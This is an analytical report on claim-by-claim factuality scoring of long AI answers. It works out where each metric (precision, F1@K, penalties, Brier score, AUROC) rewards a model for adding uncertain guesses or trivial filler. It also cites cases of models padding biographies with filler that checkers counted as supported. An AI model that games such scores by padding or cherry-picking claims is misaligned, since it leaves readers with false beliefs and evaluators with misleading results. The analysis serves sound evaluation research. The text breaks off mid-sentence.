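# Scoring Long AI Answers Claim by Claim, and the Incentive to Add Uncertain Claims

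## How a long answer is split into claims and scored

Long-form factuality evaluation measures how much of a language model's long answer is true. Such answers, for example biographies or explanations, often mix correct statements with errors. Since 2023, researchers have commonly split each answer into single statements, checked each statement against a source such as Wikipedia or a web search, and combined the verdicts into one score. Researchers use the score to rank models, and developers also train models to raise it, so the scoring formula affects how much a model writes and how readily it includes uncertain claims.

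The method splits an answer into claims, each a single statement that a checker can test on its own. Some papers call these atomic claims or atomic facts.

A single right-or-wrong grade works for a question with one answer, such as a birth year, but works badly for a biography. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found that biographies from three commercial systems contained between 26 and 41 facts on average. In their analysis, even single sentences were too coarse to grade, because ChatGPT's sentences held an average of 4.4 pieces of information and 40% of them mixed supported and unsupported ones. If a grader fails any answer that contains an error, a biography with two thirds of its facts right gets the same zero as one with a tenth right. Such a grade also penalizes length, because an answer with thirty independent claims, each 98% likely to be true, has only about a 55%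 chance of being free of error.

### Extracting, searching and labelling

Min and colleagues introduced FActScore to replace the single grade. They picked 183 people who have Wikipedia pages and asked each system for a biography of each person. Human annotators broke every biography into facts, starting from a rough split by InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. A second group of annotators compared each fact with the English Wikipedia and labelled it "supported", "not-supported" or, if it had nothing to do with the request, "irrelevant". The score is the share of facts in an answer that are supported, averaged over the requests the system did not decline. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%.

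A claim counts as "supported" if a source the reader trusts backs it. This label is deliberately weaker than "true", so that the grader doesn't have to decide what is true when sources conflict.

Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also automated it. A language model splits the answer into facts, a search component finds relevant Wikipedia passages, and another model decides whether each fact is true given those passages. The best variant for each system came within two percentage points of the human score. Splitting seems to be the easier part. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), which compares ways to estimate doubt in long answers, reports that two of its researchers checked 410 machine-extracted claims by hand and found three omissions and one claim that misreported the answer.

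Biographies are unusually easy material for this method because they are full of names and dates. In 2024 Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind extended the method with LongFact, a set of prompts on 38 topics, and SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark of model errors, describes LongFact as half about concepts and half about particular objects, with prompts such as a request for information about the ghost orchid. SAFE checks claims with Google Search instead of a fixed encyclopedia. This provides far more evidence, but search results change over time, so scores from different dates are hard to compare.

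Web search also required a change in extraction. FActScore could leave "His notable film credits include The Game" as it stood, because the person's article had already been identified. A search query has to include the person's name, so SAFE has a model rewrite each claim to name its subject. A model then judges whether the claim is relevant enough to check.

Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) objected in *VERISCORE* that FActScore and SAFE treat everything in an answer as checkable. SAFE extracted items like "My grandpa assembled a TV" and "3.2 is a number" from ordinary prose. It also split one statement about Longwood House, a Napoleonic museum, into four overlapping claims, the first of which was that Longwood House is a place. Their tool, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state with the details of time and place needed to identify it. It leaves out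 advice, opinion and fiction. The extracting model reads each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, so it can replace pronouns with names as it extracts claims, without SAFE's separate rewriting step. Three annotators made 360 comparisons between the two tools' claim lists and preferred SAFE's list only 26 times.

VeriScore then submits each claim as a search query and passes up to ten results to a model, which decides whether they support the claim. Song and colleagues first used separate labels for contradicted and inconclusive claims. They later merged them into "unsupported" because annotators who checked 320 claims found support for 55%, a contradiction for under 3%, and no settled answer for the remaining 42%. "Unsupported" therefore usually means that the search results did not confirm the claim, and only occasionally that they contradicted it.

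Newer tools mostly make the same procedure more efficient. *VeriFastScore* (2025) trains a small model to extract and verify all the claims in roughly one pass. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), FaStFact skips the search for claims that a model can already judge with confidence. VeriScore itself is still in use as the main measure in *Only Say What You Know* (2026), where OpenAI's GPT-5 extracts and checks the claims.

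### From verdicts to a score

Suppose a model could make ten claims about a person and rank them from most to least likely to be true. It writes the first seven and stops. A checker finds that five of the seven are supported. For simplicity, assume that a claim is supported exactly when it is true.

| Claim | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of being true | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
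| Verdict | true | true | true | false | true | true | false | not written | not written | not written |

The ordering is a simplification, but real answers tend to follow a similar pattern. Min and colleagues found that precision fell towards the end of a biography in all three systems, probably because nationality and profession come early and are common in the training text, and because earlier errors carry over into later sentences.

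Precision is the number of supported claims divided by all claims in the answer, which here is 5/7, or 0.71. FActScore reports this number, but used alone it favours answers with few claims. A model that wrote only claim 1 and got it right would score 1.0. This problem appeared in the 2023 results, where the 7-billion-parameter versions of two open models, Alpaca and Vicuna, both had a precision of around 40%. Alpaca wrote about 17 facts per biography and Vicuna about 46, so Vicuna's biographies contained more than twice as many supported facts and more than twice as many unsupported ones.

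The detail level is the number of supported claims, which is 5 in the example. Turning that count into a fraction requires a number to divide by, but there is no complete list of the facts a good biography should contain. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls defining such a list infeasible for open-ended writing. Wei and colleagues instead use a target number of supported claims, K. Recall at K is the number of supported claims divided by K, capped at 1, so with a target of eight the example answer gets 5/8, or 0.63.

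F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall at K, an average that sits closer to the lower of the two. Write S for the supported claims and T for all claims in the answer. Then

P = S/T,  R = min(1, S/K),  F1@K = 2PR/(P + R),

and an answer with no supported claims gets zero. The seven-claim answer has an F1@8 of 0.67. As long as S does not exceed K, the formula reduces to 2S/(T + K), which gives 10/15 in the example. Every further claim adds 1 to the denominator, and a supported one also adds 2 to the numerator.

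The choice of K determines how much a longer answer can raise the score. *HalluLens* reports that GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 on LongFact when K was 64 and 66.4 when K was 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision of the models tested, 92.8, but an F1@64 of only 73.5 because it made too few supported claims. VeriScore sets K separately for each kind of task, at the median number of claims across all the tested models: 26 for biographies, 32 for LongFact and 11 for a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. (*Only Say What You Know* uses the median number of supported claims instead, so two papers that both report "VeriScore" may use different values of K.) Song and colleagues themselves warned that VeriScore favours longer outputs. One version of GPT-3.5 averaged about 16 sentences per answer and scored 56.0, while a later version averaged under 9 and scored 43.5. They attributed the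 drop to the later version's shorter answers.

The prompts can also encourage long answers. *FactAlign* (Huang and Chen, 2024) followed SAFE's procedure and added a line to every prompt asking for as many details and examples as possible. With that instruction, a long answer is what the user asked for. It is harder to defend as a reply to a casual question, but the formula treats both cases the same way.

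These formulas also treat every claim as equally important. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that is accurate throughout but doesn't explain how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. *Beyond Precision* (2026) instead builds a reference set of facts from retrieved documents and measures how well an answer covers it. This removes the arbitrary target but makes the score depend on which facts the person or model compiling the set includes.

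### Confidence and calibration

Precision, recall and F1@K do not account for the model's confidence in each claim, which is the probability it gives to the claim being true. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) have a model write its answer as a list of claims with its confidence beside each. In their illustration, a biographical date that the model could not verify gets 0.3. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) distinguish this stated confidence from the probabilities that the model computes internally for each word and from behaviour such as hedging or refusing. They note that a model can do well on one of these signals and badly on another.

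Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often claims made with that confidence are true. If a model gives 0.75 to a hundred claims and 75 of them are true, it is perfectly calibrated at that level, though this doesn't show which 25 are wrong. Researchers use several scores to summarise calibration over many claims. The calculations here use the seven claims the model wrote, with the probabilities in the table as its stated confidences.

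Expected calibration error groups claims by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of claims that are true in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. The four claims above 0.8 have an average confidence of 0.92, and three are true, so the gap is 0.17. The other three have an average confidence of 0.62, and two are true, so the gap is 0.05. The weighted average is 0.12. Putting all seven claims into one group lowers the error to 0.08 even though the model hasn't changed, which is why Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense criticize papers for rarely justifying their grouping.

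The Brier score is the squared difference between the model's confidence in a claim and the outcome (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false), averaged over all the claims. Lower scores are better. The score here is 0.16, and nearly two thirds of that comes from claim 4, which was false even though the model's confidence in it was 0.85.

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim has higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one. If an answer has five true claims and two false ones, there are ten true-false pairs. If the true claim has higher confidence in eight of them and lower confidence in the other two, the AUROC is 0.8. Random confidence scores would give 0.5 on average.

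The scores can disagree sharply. If the model had attached the same confidence, 5/7, to all seven claims, its expected calibration error would be exactly zero, even though a reader could not use that confidence to decide which claims to doubt. The Brier score would worsen to 0.20 and the AUROC would drop to 0.5. AUROC, in turn, ignores calibration because it depends only on the order of the confidences, so a model could subtract 0.2 from every one of them and keep its 0.8. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model gets the best expected score by reporting its actual probabilities. That guarantee applies to the confidence attached to a given claim, but not to the choice of which claims to make.

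All three scores also need a verdict for every claim, and checkers cannot always give one. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) had a model write exactly five claims, with confidences, about each of 20 people. The Wikipedia articles confirmed or contradicted only 88 of the 100 claims, even after a hand check of every claim that the automatic judge had marked as contradicted.

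### Guesses and filler

Padding means adding claims because they raise a score, though they do little for the reader. These claims are either guesses or filler. A guess is a claim in which the model has low confidence, such as claim 8 in the table, at 0.35. A filler claim is true but irrelevant, trivial or repeated.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of filler that VeriScore marked as supported. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, a model answered that it had no information about him, then added that garden designers plan gardens and take account of climate and soil type. Another biography stated twice, in almost the same words, that its subject was a community leader, and VeriScore counted both statements.

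Adding filler is safer for the score than adding claim 8, which is uncertain. Adding one certain but useless claim to the seven-claim answer raises both precision and recall to 6/8, which takes F1@8 from 0.67 to 0.75. Adding claim 8 instead also raises the score to 0.75 if the claim is true, but lowers it to 0.63 if it is false. Filler wastes the reader's time, whereas a wrong guess leaves them with a false belief.

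Guesses and filler also need different remedies. Better calibration can help a reader or developer pick out guesses, but it doesn't help with filler, to which a model may correctly assign a confidence of 0.99. A relevance check can catch filler but will let a relevant guess through. The original human-scored FActScore did penalise irrelevant facts, since its published percentages leave them in the denominator. ChatGPT's score of 58.3% is the 50.0% supported divided by the 85.8% of cases where it responded. The automated version checks only whether each fact is true. SAFE includes a relevance check, but Song and colleagues left that step out of VeriScore after finding that more than half of the claims it removed from a small sample were relevant. Leaving it out kept those relevant claims in the count but also let filler in.

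Suppose all ten claims in the table would interest the reader. If the model stops after claim 4, its expected precision is 0.92, but its expected recall at 8 is only 0.46. If it writes all ten, expected recall rises to about 0.77 and expected precision falls to 0.62. Where should the model stop to get the highest score?

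## How unsure a claim can be and still raise the score

Each scoring formula has its own inclusion threshold, the probability of being true above which adding a claim raises the expected score. A model that maximises its expected score adds claims in order from most to least likely to be true, and stops at the first one below the threshold.

The calculations assume that the model knows how likely each claim is to be true, that the claims are independent, and that the checker makes no mistakes. None of these assumptions holds for real answers. For example, errors early in a biography probably cause later ones. Most of the formulas still hold when claims are linked, because the expected number of supported claims is the sum of their probabilities either way. Independence matters most for tests that give a whole answer a single verdict. Except for results credited to a named work, the numbers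 below come from calculations made for this report, not from experiments.

The table shows what to expect if the model writes only its first claim, its first two, and so on. Bold marks the highest value in each of the last four columns.

| Claims written | Probability of the last one | Expected precision | Expected reward at a cost of 0.6 per claim | Expected F1@8 | Chance of no error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
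| 1 | 0.98 | **0.980** | 0.38 | 0.218 | **0.980** |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.965 | 0.73 | 0.386 | 0.931 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.943 | 1.03 | 0.515 | 0.838 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.920 | 1.28 | 0.613 | 0.712 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.886 | 1.43 | 0.682 | 0.534 |
| 6 | 0.65 | 0.847 | **1.48** | 0.726 | 0.347 |
| 7 | 0.45 | 0.790 | 1.33 | **0.737** | 0.156 |
| 8 | 0.35 | 0.735 | 1.08 | 0.735 | 0.055 |
| 9 | 0.20 | 0.676 | 0.68 | 0.715 | 0.011 |
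| 10 | 0.10 | 0.618 | 0.18 | 0.686 | 0.001 |

Skipping a likely claim and writing a less likely one instead never helps the score. *Optimizing F-Measures* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2012) cites a 1995 theorem by Lewis for the family of scores that includes F1. If the items are independent, the best selection always consists of the most probable ones. For ten claims, this cuts the possible answers from 1,024 to eleven, one for each number of claims from zero to ten.

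### Points and penalties for each claim

The simplest reward is one point for every supported claim. A claim with probability p adds p points on average, which is never negative, so the threshold is 0. The model writes all ten claims, including claim 10, which is 90% likely to be false. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an even looser reward that counted claims without checking them and led to the lowest accuracy on three benchmarks.

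Subtracting e points for every claim, true or false, prevents this. A claim then adds p − e on average, so it raises the score only if p is above e. Liu and Wang train with this reward and set e to 0.6. At that setting, the model writes six of the ten claims and leaves out claim 7, which has a 0.45 probability of being true. They explain that without the deduction, a model can raise its score by making many claims, many of them incorrect or doubtful. When e is 1.0, even a certain claim adds nothing, and they found that setting too conservative.

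Another option is to deduct points only for false claims, so that a true claim earns 1 point and a false one loses w points. A claim with probability p of being true then adds p − w(1 − p) on average, which is positive when p is above w/(1 + w). The threshold is 0.5 when w is 1 and 0.9 when w is 9. This rule is equivalent to deducting a fixed amount for every claim, true or false, except that the scores are on a different scale. With a fixed deduction of 0.6, a true claim gains 0.4 and a false one loses 0.6, which is 1.5 times as much. Setting w to 1.5 gives the same ratio and the same threshold of 0.6.

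Under either scheme, the designer sets the threshold directly, and the decision to include a claim doesn't depend on the rest of the answer. But a designer can easily remove the threshold by accident. Liu and Wang also tried a combined reward that adds a calibration bonus to each claim, equal to 1 minus the squared gap between confidence and outcome. If the model states its true probability p as its confidence, the average reward for a claim is 1 + p² − 0.6, which is never below 0.4. The model therefore earns 0.4 points for adding a claim it knows to be false, as long as it gives that claim zero confidence, so the reward encourages it to write more claims whether or not they are true. Liu and Wang offer other explanations for the poor calibration they got from this reward.

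### Precision, and the effect of adding one

Precision is an average, so a new claim raises it only if the claim's probability is above the current precision. On a ranked list, every claim is less likely than those before it. Adding the second claim lowers expected precision from 0.98 to 0.965, so a model scored on precision should stop after one.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, designed a training reward to avoid such short answers. With S supported claims out of T, it is

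S/(T + 1) + λ·log(1 + S) + μ·J,

where J is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than a reference model's answer, and 0 otherwise. The first part is nearly precision, with a 1 in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when an answer has no claims. The second part rewards detail, and the logarithm makes each further supported claim worth less than the one before. The weights λ and μ set the importance of detail and of the judge's preference. The thresholds below leave out J, which depends on the judge's view of the whole answer.

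Suppose an answer has 29 claims and 20 of them are supported. The first part of the reward is 20/30. Adding a claim changes it to 21/31 if the claim is true and 20/31 if it is false, so the expected value rises only if the claim has more than a 0.67 probability of being true. A true claim also adds λ·log(22/21), or about 0.047λ, to the second part of the reward. This lowers the threshold to 0.66 when λ is 0.01 and to 0.58 when λ is 0.1. Chen and colleagues tried both of these non-zero values, but their main model uses a λ of 0.

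The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero, but it also acts like one extra unsupported claim in every answer, which matters less in a longer answer. An answer with 9 of 10 claims supported scores 9/11, or 0.82, while one with 27 of 30 supported scores 27/31, or 0.87, although both have a precision of 0.9. On the ten-claim list, the first part of the reward alone is highest at five claims, while plain precision is highest at one. A λ of 0.1 doesn't change this, though claim 6 then falls just short of raising the reward. In long answers, the 1 has little effect on the threshold. With 20 of 29 claims supported, the threshold is 0.67 with the 1 and 0.69 under plain precision.

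Filler claims easily pass all of these thresholds because the model can be almost certain that they are true. The judge's preference is the only part of this reward that could penalize filler, but Amatya and colleagues found that the full reward still rises with the number of filler claims.

### Half of the current F1

F1@K has a lower threshold than precision because a supported claim also brings the answer closer to the target of K. Up to that target, the score is 2S/(T + K), the harmonic mean of S/T and S/K. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reports that an answer with ten supported claims and no errors has a precision of 1 but an F1@32 of 0.476, which matches the formula's value of 20/42.

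Now let S stand for the expected number of supported claims and add a claim with probability p. The expected score rises if

2(S + p)/(T + K + 1) > 2S/(T + K).

Multiplying out leaves p > S/(T + K), and the right-hand side is half of the current F1@K.

With a target of eight, the expected score after six claims is 0.726, so the threshold for adding another is 0.363. Claim 7, with a 0.45 probability of being true, is worth adding. It raises the expected score to 0.737 and the threshold to 0.369. Claim 8, at 0.35, is slightly below that threshold. The best answer therefore has seven claims, and the seventh is more likely to be false than true. An imperfect checker can make more claims worth adding. If the checker accepted a fifth of false claims and rejected a tenth of true ones, the best answer would also include claim 8.

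This rule is older than F1@K. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proved it for systems that decide which labels apply to an item, such as subject headings for an article. In that setting, F1 is 2tp/(2tp + fp + fn), where tp is the number of labels correctly applied, fp the number wrongly applied, and fn the number missed. F1@K has the same form, with S as tp, T − S as fp, and the shortfall K − S as fn.

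Their proof considers a small group of borderline cases with the same probability p. Let a be the number of cases in the group where the label applies and b the number where it doesn't. If the system applies the label to the whole group, its score is

2(tp + a)/(2tp + 2a + fp + b + fn).

If it leaves the group out, the a cases become misses and the score is

2tp/(2tp + fp + fn + a).

The first score is at least as high as the second when a/b ≥ tp/(tp + fp + fn + a). The extra a on the right becomes negligible as the group shrinks. If the probabilities are calibrated, a/b equals p/(1 − p), so the condition becomes

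p/(1 − p) ≥ tp/(tp + fp + fn),

which rearranges to p ≥ tp/(2tp + fp + fn). That is half of F1, measured at the best possible selection.

F1 cannot exceed 1, so the threshold cannot exceed 0.5. While an answer is below the target, a claim never has to be more likely true than false to raise F1@K, however good the answer already is.

The threshold also depends on the other items, whereas Lipton and colleagues note that with fixed penalties for each type of error it does not. In their example, a label with a probability of 0.1 is worth applying if it is the most probable one available. Among a large number of labels at 0.5, the threshold is about one third, so the same label should be left out. For long answers, this means that the less the model knows, the more unsure a claim can be and still raise the score. A claim with a 0.35 probability of being correct lowers the score of a good biography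 of a famous person but raises the score of a poor biography of an obscure one.

The extreme case is a model that cannot separate its good guesses from its bad ones. Lipton and colleagues proved that a classifier which gives every case the same probability maximises expected F1 by accepting all of them, however low that probability is. The same holds for F1@K below the target. If every claim has a probability of 0.1, writing T of them gives an expected score of 0.2T/(T + K), which rises with each added claim. Lipton and colleagues examined this problem in biomedical articles indexed with a vocabulary of 26,853 terms. When a system loses the information it needs to predict a rare term, maximising F1 for each term separately makes it apply that term frequently, which they call "far from desirable".

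### How the target changes the incentive

Raising K lowers the threshold, because K appears only in the denominator of S/(T + K). The next table gives the best stopping point on the ten-claim list for five targets.

| Target K | Claims written | Probability of the last one | Expected F1@K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 16 | 8 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| 32 | 9 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
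| 64 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

The two largest targets are in current use. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* reports F1@32 for one of its benchmarks and F1@64 for two others, including LongFact. Ten candidate claims are few for a target of 64, and an answer with more supported claims would face a higher threshold. With 50 of 55 claims supported, for example, the threshold would be 0.42.

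*Long-Form Factuality in Large Language Models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the ranking of models is fairly stable once K is large enough. This may be because T makes less difference as K grows, and the score approaches 2S/K, which depends only on the number of supported claims for a given K. Stable rankings are therefore weak evidence that a large K is a good choice, since a count of supported claims has a threshold of 0, meaning that adding a claim with any chance of being supported raises the expected score.

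Once an answer has K supported claims, recall stays at 1, so a further claim can affect only precision and the threshold jumps. With a target of K = 8, an answer with 7 of 9 claims supported has a threshold of 0.41. One more supported claim makes it 8 of 10 and raises the threshold to 0.81, just above the answer's precision of 0.80. In practice the change is more gradual, because a model writes without the verdicts and can only estimate whether it has reached the target.

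How many answers reach K supported claims depends on how researchers choose K. Song and colleagues set it at the median number of claims, supported or not, so an answer of median length reaches K only if every claim in it is supported, and a shorter answer cannot reach it. The lower threshold therefore applies to at least half of the answers, or very nearly half, and guessing can raise their scores. If the tested models all wrote longer answers, K would rise and the threshold would fall further for an unchanged answer. Setting K at the median number of supported claims would lower it, and about half of the answers used to calculate it should then reach or pass it.

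Chen and colleagues call K a "semi-arbitrary constant" and avoid choosing it by reporting precision and the number of supported claims separately. These two numbers don't imply a threshold until someone has to use them to decide which model is better.

Filler also raises the threshold for guesses. Suppose the model has a target of 32 and can add twenty filler claims, each 99% likely to be true. The filler raises the threshold for further claims from about 0.15 to 0.43, and the best answer no longer includes claims 8 and 9. A model with plenty of filler available therefore has less reason to guess. A relevance check that removes filler from the count lowers the threshold again, so some guesses that the filler had ruled out become worthwhile again.

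### Charging for length

Evaluators faced a similar problem two decades earlier at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its 2003 question-answering track included definition questions alongside questions with short answers (Voorhees, 2003, *Overview of the TREC 2003 Question Answering Track*). In slides, Harman gives "Who is Vlad the Impaler?" as an example of a definition question and notes that systems could return any number of text strings of any length.

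Voorhees's *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* reports that in the organisers' pilot of their scoring method, human assessors could agree on which facts, or "nuggets", a good definition should contain, and could check which of them appeared in an answer. This was enough to measure recall. But listing everything else in an answer proved unworkable, so there was no denominator for precision. Recall alone would have had a threshold of 0, since a system could get a perfect score by returning the entire document collection.

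They used length as a rough substitute. Each matched nugget earned an allowance of 100 characters, not counting spaces. An answer within its allowance had a precision of 1. For a longer answer, precision was 1 − (length − allowance)/length, which simplifies to allowance/length. *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track* (Voorhees, 2004) gives the same rule and says that the evaluation methods were the same as in 2003.

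The threshold therefore depends on the guess's length. Once an answer is over its allowance, adding a string of c characters raises expected precision if the string's chance of matching a nugget is above c/100 times the current precision. A 50-character guess needs only half the chance of matching that a 100-character guess needs.

The final score, however, gave much more weight to recall. The 2003 track weighted it five times as heavily as precision, according to Harman, and the 2004 overview gives a weight of three. Suppose the assessor's list has three vital nuggets, and a 300-character answer matches two of them plus one minor nugget. With a weight of five, the answer scores 0.675. Adding 300 characters that match nothing would lower the score only to 0.658, while matching the missing vital nugget would raise it to 0.981. The extra text therefore raises the expected score if it has more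 than about a 5% chance of containing that nugget. With a weight of three, the threshold is 14%, and with equal weights the extra text could never raise the score.

Voorhees called the weight of five arbitrary and said it partly reflected how crude the length measure was. When the pilot's organisers reduced the weight, a system averaging 165 characters per answer moved to the top of the ranking, and one averaging 1,237 fell to the bottom. Weighting recall more heavily in F1@K would likewise lower the threshold for adding a claim. The general formula in Ye and colleagues' paper weights recall by a factor β. The algebra used for F1@K then gives a threshold of F/(1 + β²), where F is the current score. With β at 3, the threshold would never be above 0.1.

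TREC's method handled filler better than F1@K does. A minor nugget increased the length allowance but not recall, a repeated nugget counted only once, and anything not on the assessor's list only added to the answer's length. But a person had to write that list for each question, which F1@K avoids by using a fixed target K.

### One verdict for the whole answer

Some tests instead fail an answer if it contains any error. If the claims are independent, the chance of passing is the product of their probabilities, which is 0.53 for the top five claims on the list and 0.16 for the top seven. Every uncertain claim lowers that chance, so the threshold is effectively 1, and a model scored only in this way would write as little as possible.

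How much a new claim lowers the chance of passing depends on what the answer already contains. Adding claim 7 lowers it from 0.35 to 0.16, but adding claim 10 lowers it only from 0.011 to 0.001. If developers combined this test with even a small reward for detail, a model whose answer was already almost certain to fail would have little reason to leave out further guesses.

These figures also depend heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. If errors tended to occur together, for instance because the model had confused two people with the same name, the chance of passing could be much higher for the same individual probabilities. For the top seven claims, it could be as high as 0.45, the probability of the least likely one.

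A single verdict on a whole answer can also favour longer answers if it comes from a score that rewards length. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* labels an answer an error when its F1@32 falls below a cut-off, and tests several cut-offs. At a cut-off of 0.5, the all-true ten-claim answer that scores 0.476 would count as an error. Adding one more true claim, even a trivial one, would raise its score to 0.512, and the answer would no longer count as an error.

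## Why calibration scores change when the model picks the claims

A developer could also ask the model to attach a confidence to every claim, then grade those confidences with the Brier score. A guess would do less harm because the model would mark it as a guess. But the model still chooses the claims, and that choice alone can halve its score.

### What a proper scoring rule guarantees

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) defines a strictly proper scoring rule for one forecaster and one event, so its guarantee of honesty covers one claim at a time. Let q be the probability that a claim is true, p the confidence that the model states, and z the outcome (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false). The expected Brier score for the claim is

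q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The model controls the first term on the right and can make it zero by stating p = q. For claim 5 on the ten-claim list, which has a 0.75 probability of being true, stating the honest confidence of 0.75 gives an expected score of 0.19, and stating 0.95 raises it to 0.23. The second term is the variance of the outcome, which the model can change only by choosing a different claim. It is 0.25 for a claim that is equally likely to be true or false and close to zero for one that is almost certainly true or false.

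This second term doesn't affect comparisons when everyone forecasts the same events. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) shows that a forecaster's expected average score equals their accuracy up to a constant that depends on the variances of the events, so forecasters of the same events have the same constant. Two models that write different biographies have different constants, so one may get a better Brier score just by making easier claims.

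Propriety also doesn't determine how hard a model should work to find things out. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) points out that all proper rules reward accurately reporting the belief one ends up with, but some reward the effort of gathering information more than others.

### Forecasters who choose their questions

This problem arose on forecasting websites before it arose in long-form evaluation. On sites such as Good Judgment Open, people give probabilities for future events and choose which questions to answer. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) proved in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that a forecaster who wants a low average Brier score should skip some questions even when they know the exact probability.

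Their Theorem 1 states that a forecaster whose current average score is t(1 − t), with t at most 0.5, should answer only questions with a probability below t or above 1 − t. In the proof, an honest forecast on a question with probability q between t and 0.5 has an expected score of q(1 − q). Because x(1 − x) increases as x goes from 0 to 0.5, this is larger than t(1 − t), so answering makes the average worse. The same argument applies to probabilities between 0.5 and 1 − t, with yes and no swapped.

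The theorem also applies to claims. The ten-claim list has an expected Brier score of 0.142 if the model includes every claim and reports its confidence honestly, which makes t about 0.17. Claims 5 to 9 all fall between 0.17 and 0.83, so the model should drop them. The remaining claims, 1 to 4 and 10, have an expected score of 0.075. The model has deleted a claim that is 75% likely to be true but kept one that is 90% likely to be false. Applying the rule again to the shorter answer removes claims 3, 4 and 10, and a third round leaves only claim 1.

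A second theorem identifies forecasts that worsen the average score whether the claim is true or false. If the average is b², these are the forecasts between b and 1 − b. For the ten-claim list, that range is 0.38 to 0.62. Claim 7, at 0.45, scores 0.20 if false and 0.30 if true, both worse than the average of 0.142.

Sempere and Lawsen object that choosing easier questions is not a skill worth rewarding when people need answers to the hard ones. Forecasters can choose only from the questions that a website has posted, but a language model writes its own claims, so it can always add more easy ones.

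### Diluting the average

Suppose the model keeps all ten claims and adds ten filler claims, each with a 0.99 probability of being true. Each filler claim has an expected score of 0.0099, so the average over twenty claims falls from 0.142 to 0.076, even though the model has no new information about its subject. To get a similar improvement from research, it would have to find out for certain whether claims 6, 7 and 8 are true, which would lower the average to 0.072.

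Adding claims that are almost certainly false lowers the average Brier score just as well. A claim with a 0.01 probability of being true, marked 0.01, also has an expected score of 0.0099, because the Brier score treats a claim and its denial alike. "She was an astronaut" at 0.01 gets the same score as "She was not an astronaut" at 0.99. Adding ten claims at 0.5 would instead raise the average to 0.196. Reporting precision next to the Brier score exposes padding with false claims, but not padding with true ones.

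Expected calibration error and AUROC also change when claims are added. The next table shows the effect of adding ten claims, in three different ways, to the earlier seven-claim answer with two errors. It uses the same two confidence groups as before, one above 0.8 and one for everything else.

| Answer | Brier score | Expected calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original seven claims | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.80 |
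| Plus ten true claims marked 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.93 |
| Plus ten false claims marked 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.97 |
| Plus ten claims marked 0.5, half of them true | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.72 |

Expected calibration error falls in all three cases, because well-calibrated claims of any kind lower the average gap between confidence and accuracy. AUROC rises when the new claims are easy to rank, because each obviously true claim ranks above both of the old false claims and each obviously false claim ranks below all five of the old true ones.

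This weakens one common reason for preferring AUROC. Liu and Wang rely on it more than on the other two because those can give a good score to a model that assigns every claim the average accuracy as its confidence. AUROC does not give such a model a good score, but a model can still raise its AUROC by adding easy claims, and in this example it comes close to the maximum of 1.

The extraction step can also change the set of claims. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 writes long reasoning before it answers, and that extracting claims from all of it adds many intermediate steps with weakly calibrated confidence. An evaluator who extracted claims only from the final answer would score the same model on a different set of claims.

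### Adding the scores up

Summing the scores prevents dilution, because an easy claim can no longer offset a hard one. But Brier scores are penalties and never negative, so a model that minimised the sum would write nothing. The ten-claim answer has an expected total of 1.42, while an empty answer has a total of zero.

Designers can offset the penalty with a reward for being right. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained models to give one answer and one confidence per question. The reward was z − (z − p)², where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and p is the stated confidence. They prove that a model can't gain by choosing an answer that is certain to be wrong, even though it could then state a confidence of zero and lose nothing on calibration. If an answer has probability q of being right and the model states that confidence, it earns q − q(1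 − q), or q², on average, so the most likely answer always earns the most.

The proof requires a bounded scoring rule. If the logarithmic score replaces the Brier score, an answer that is certain to be wrong earns 0, while an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right earns −0.19 on average. The wrong answer therefore scores better unless the alternative is at least about 65% likely to be right.

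The theorem compares different answers to one question and doesn't cover how many claims to make. If a long answer earned z − (z − p)² for every claim, each would add q², which is never negative, so the threshold for including a claim would be 0.

Liu and Wang's joint reward has two further terms. Each claim earns

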